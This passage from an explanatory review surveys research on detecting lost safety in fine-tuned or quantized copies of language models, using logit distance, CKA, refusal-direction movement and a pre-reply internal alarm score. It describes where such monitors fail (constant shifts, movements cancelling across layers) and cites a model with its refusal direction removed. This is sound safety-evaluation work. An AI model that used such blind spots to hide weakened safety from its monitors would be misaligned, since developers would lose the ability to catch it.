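where m is the number of dimensions in the representation and μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their m main directions. With m = 100 and μ = 0.5, a logit distance of 2 guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.92, while a distance of 8 guarantees nothing. The two models must have the same labels and the same number of dimensions, there must be more labels than dimensions, and μ must be above zero.

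A second theorem limits how far the representations are from being related by the linear map that identical outputs would imply. This dissimilarity is at most

√(2m / (k − 1)) · d / σ,

where k is the number of labels and σ is the smallest singular value of any matrix built, like L, from m token vectors and a reference token. Every such matrix must be invertible. A language model offers an astronomical number of choices, so σ could be tiny and the bound correspondingly weak.

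The logit distance d also limits changes in behaviour. The paper proves that KL divergence is at most d²/2, so by Pinsker's inequality the mean total variation between next-token probabilities is at most d/2. If the first token decides whether a model refuses, a logit distance of 0.02 on the test prompts means that its refusal rate changes by at most one percentage point.

The KL divergence also bounds the logit distance d, but the bound is too loose to be much use for language models. If every label has a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then d² is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 0.00002, and even at that value the bound allows a logit distance of 48 when the KL divergence is only 0.0001 nats.

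The logit distance might therefore give the early warning that KL couldn't. In the earlier example, it is already about 17 when the refusal margin has fallen from 40 to 16. But it would be just as large if the margin had risen from 40 to 64, and in a real vocabulary it also counts changes to thousands of tokens that the model will almost never write, so it could raise many false alarms. The paper doesn't test it on refusal.

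The experiments instead train a student model to copy a teacher by matching either its probabilities (with KL) or its logits. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the two kinds of student were about equally accurate (48% and 49%), but mean CCA with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL students and 0.76 for the logit-trained ones. On pictures of birds, a linear classifier could barely read attributes such as crest colour from the KL student, but its score on one logit-trained student was within 17 points of its score on the teacher. The logit-trained bird students also had a smaller KL from the teacher, so part of their advantage may come from copying it better overall.

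This could matter to a developer who monitors a model's activations for signs of danger, because a copy might be close to the original in KL and still need a new monitor. However, all of these theorems concern only the last layer, and many monitors use earlier layers.

### Similarity between unrelated models

Unrelated models can have similar representations and still behave differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The main analysis covers the 91 pairs formed by 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights each.

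Mean CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Maths was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. When two models gave different answers to a problem, their CKA averaged 0.951, compared with 0.906 when they agreed. In these comparisons, higher similarity usually went with worse performance and more disagreement.

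Much of the similarity may not come from learning. Untrained models with random weights had a mean CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang also report that similarity falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a classifier can first predict whether the answer will be correct. That result is less certain, because elsewhere they give 0.917 for deep layers. CKA can also be misleadingly high when there are few prompts relative to the number of activations, and these groups had only about 200 problems each.

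Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, found that the similarity of two models' representations predicted how well they worked together. They paired 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible ways, including each model with itself, and had the pairs play four cooperative games and do four creative tasks. They measured similarity beforehand, using CKA on unrelated text.

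In a game where one model guesses a secret word from the other's hint, correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least to the most similar pair. Similar models also produced less varied work, with the fitted number of distinct haikus in ten attempts falling by 3.4 as CKA rose from 0 to 1. But after controlling for identical models, shared family, shared tokenizer and difference in size, going from the least to the most similar pair raised cooperation by only 0.06 standard deviations. Working well together is also different from behaving alike, and none of the games tested refusal.

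### Similarity between a model and its copy

Fine-tuned copies are the more relevant case, and in them the size of an internal change is a poor indicator of its importance. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of four models, ranging from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed and used CKA to compare representations before and after training.

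To find which parts of the model mattered for a task, the researchers estimated how much the result would change if each internal connection carried activations from a corrupted input. They checked the estimates by making the change. Corrupting the 400 connections ranked highest by estimated effect lowered performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for random connections.

The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which weren't necessarily the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient. Their CKA scores fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

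*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in an image model that had learned new classes. CKA showed only a minor change in the model's later layers, but a test of whether those layers still worked with the original network showed severe damage.

### Movement along a refusal direction

A more targeted measure tracks movement along a direction linked to the behaviour of interest. To find a refusal direction, researchers average a model's activations over cases where it should refuse, average them over cases where it should comply, and subtract the second average from the first. If s is the result scaled to length 1, the copy's movement on a prompt is

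(h′ − h) · s,

where h and h′ are the original's and the copy's activations. A negative value means that the copy has moved away from refusal. Unlike CKA, this measure detects a constant shift. But it is not a metric, because it is zero for any change perpendicular to s, however large.

Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, extend the method to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers compute each vector by prompting a model both to show a trait and to avoid it, then taking the difference between the average activations. They can use the vector to measure how far fine-tuning moved a model, or to predict a change before fine-tuning by flagging risky training data.

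Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of LoRA with full training showed that the direction of movement can matter more than the total amount. But movement along a direction doesn't reliably indicate harm, since some of Kaya's quantized copies moved well away from refusal without becoming significantly more harmful.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, applied the measure to models that became less safe after training on harmless reasoning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 10,000 worked solutions, mostly in maths and code. The share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model or in the two models they tried from other families.

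In the layers identified as most relevant to safety, the 7-billion-weight model moved by an average of −7.08 along the safety direction. The smaller model lost almost as much safety but moved by only −0.013 on average, because large movements in different layers cancelled out. A developer therefore couldn't have used the average movement to tell how much safety each model had lost.

For individual prompts, the rank correlation between movement and the increase in harmfulness was 0.475 in the smaller model and 0.277 in the larger one. Zhu and colleagues interpret this to mean that harmfulness increased more on prompts where the model moved further from safety. A positive correlation would mean the opposite under their definition of movement, so they presumably reversed the sign. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in ranks, and they could calculate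 it only after fine-tuning.

One of their measurements needs only the original model. They found a second direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. In the middle and later layers of both models, it pointed slightly away from the safety direction. This might have predicted that reasoning training would harm safety. But they analyzed only the two models that lost safety, so their results can't show whether the same pattern appears in the others.

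### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Zhu and colleagues chose the safety-relevant layers by comparing CKA on two sets of prompts:

r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

If CKA between the original and the copy is 0.90 on harmful prompts and 0.95 on harmless ones, r is 2, so representations of harmful prompts have changed twice as much as those of harmless ones. The ratio controls for the general drift that any fine-tuning causes. It peaked at 2.27 in the smaller model and ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 over five middle layers of the larger one.

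The ratio helped locate the problem. Penalising movement along the safety direction in those five layers during training reduced the larger model's harmful replies to 11.3%. In the smaller model, the same approach stopped nearly all the movement in the seven layers around the peak, but safety didn't recover because the movement continued in later layers. When the researchers extended the penalty to 14 layers, harmful replies returned to 10.0%. Small movement in the layers that seem most relevant therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

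Like the movement itself, the ratio can be computed only after fine-tuning, so it can be used to diagnose damage but not to predict it. It also misses changes that CKA misses. For example, if fine-tuning shifted every harmful prompt's representation away from refusal by the same vector, CKA on those prompts would remain 1.

### Reading danger before the reply

A developer could also check whether an altered copy still recognises danger. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that does this before the model writes its first token. For each layer, it estimates from the current activations which words the model is ready to use later, and takes the top 100. It then counts how many of these are on a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality.

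The resulting score, SafetyAUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt produces a higher count than a harmless prompt with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The protocol needs no written reply or judge, so it takes less work than a refusal test, but the developer still has to run the copy on harmful prompts.

The researchers tested six models, each at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, on 313 harmful and 320 harmless prompts. One model's refusal direction had been removed, and another model had received extra safety training.

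| Model | SafetyAUC, 16-bit | SafetyAUC, 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |

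At 16 bits, the score clearly distinguished the model without its refusal direction from the others. It was much less useful for ranking the others, since three models with nearly the same score gave harmful replies to 2.2%, 6.7% and 34.5% of prompts. The 34.5% figure may be too high, because that model's replies tend to call a request illegal and then suggest a safe alternative, which the grader may mistake for harmful help.

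Quantization was the better test of prediction, and the protocol failed it. SafetyAUC fell most in Qwen3-1.7B, which gave slightly fewer harmful replies. A second score, which also counts words suggesting a willingness to comply, fell in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as well, but neither gave more harmful replies.

Prosvirnin and colleagues argue that internal readings can reveal weakened safety before it shows in behaviour. These falls in the readings could be early signs of weakened safety or false alarms. Finding out would require attacking the same quantized copies with stronger jailbreaks and checking whether those with lower readings fail first.
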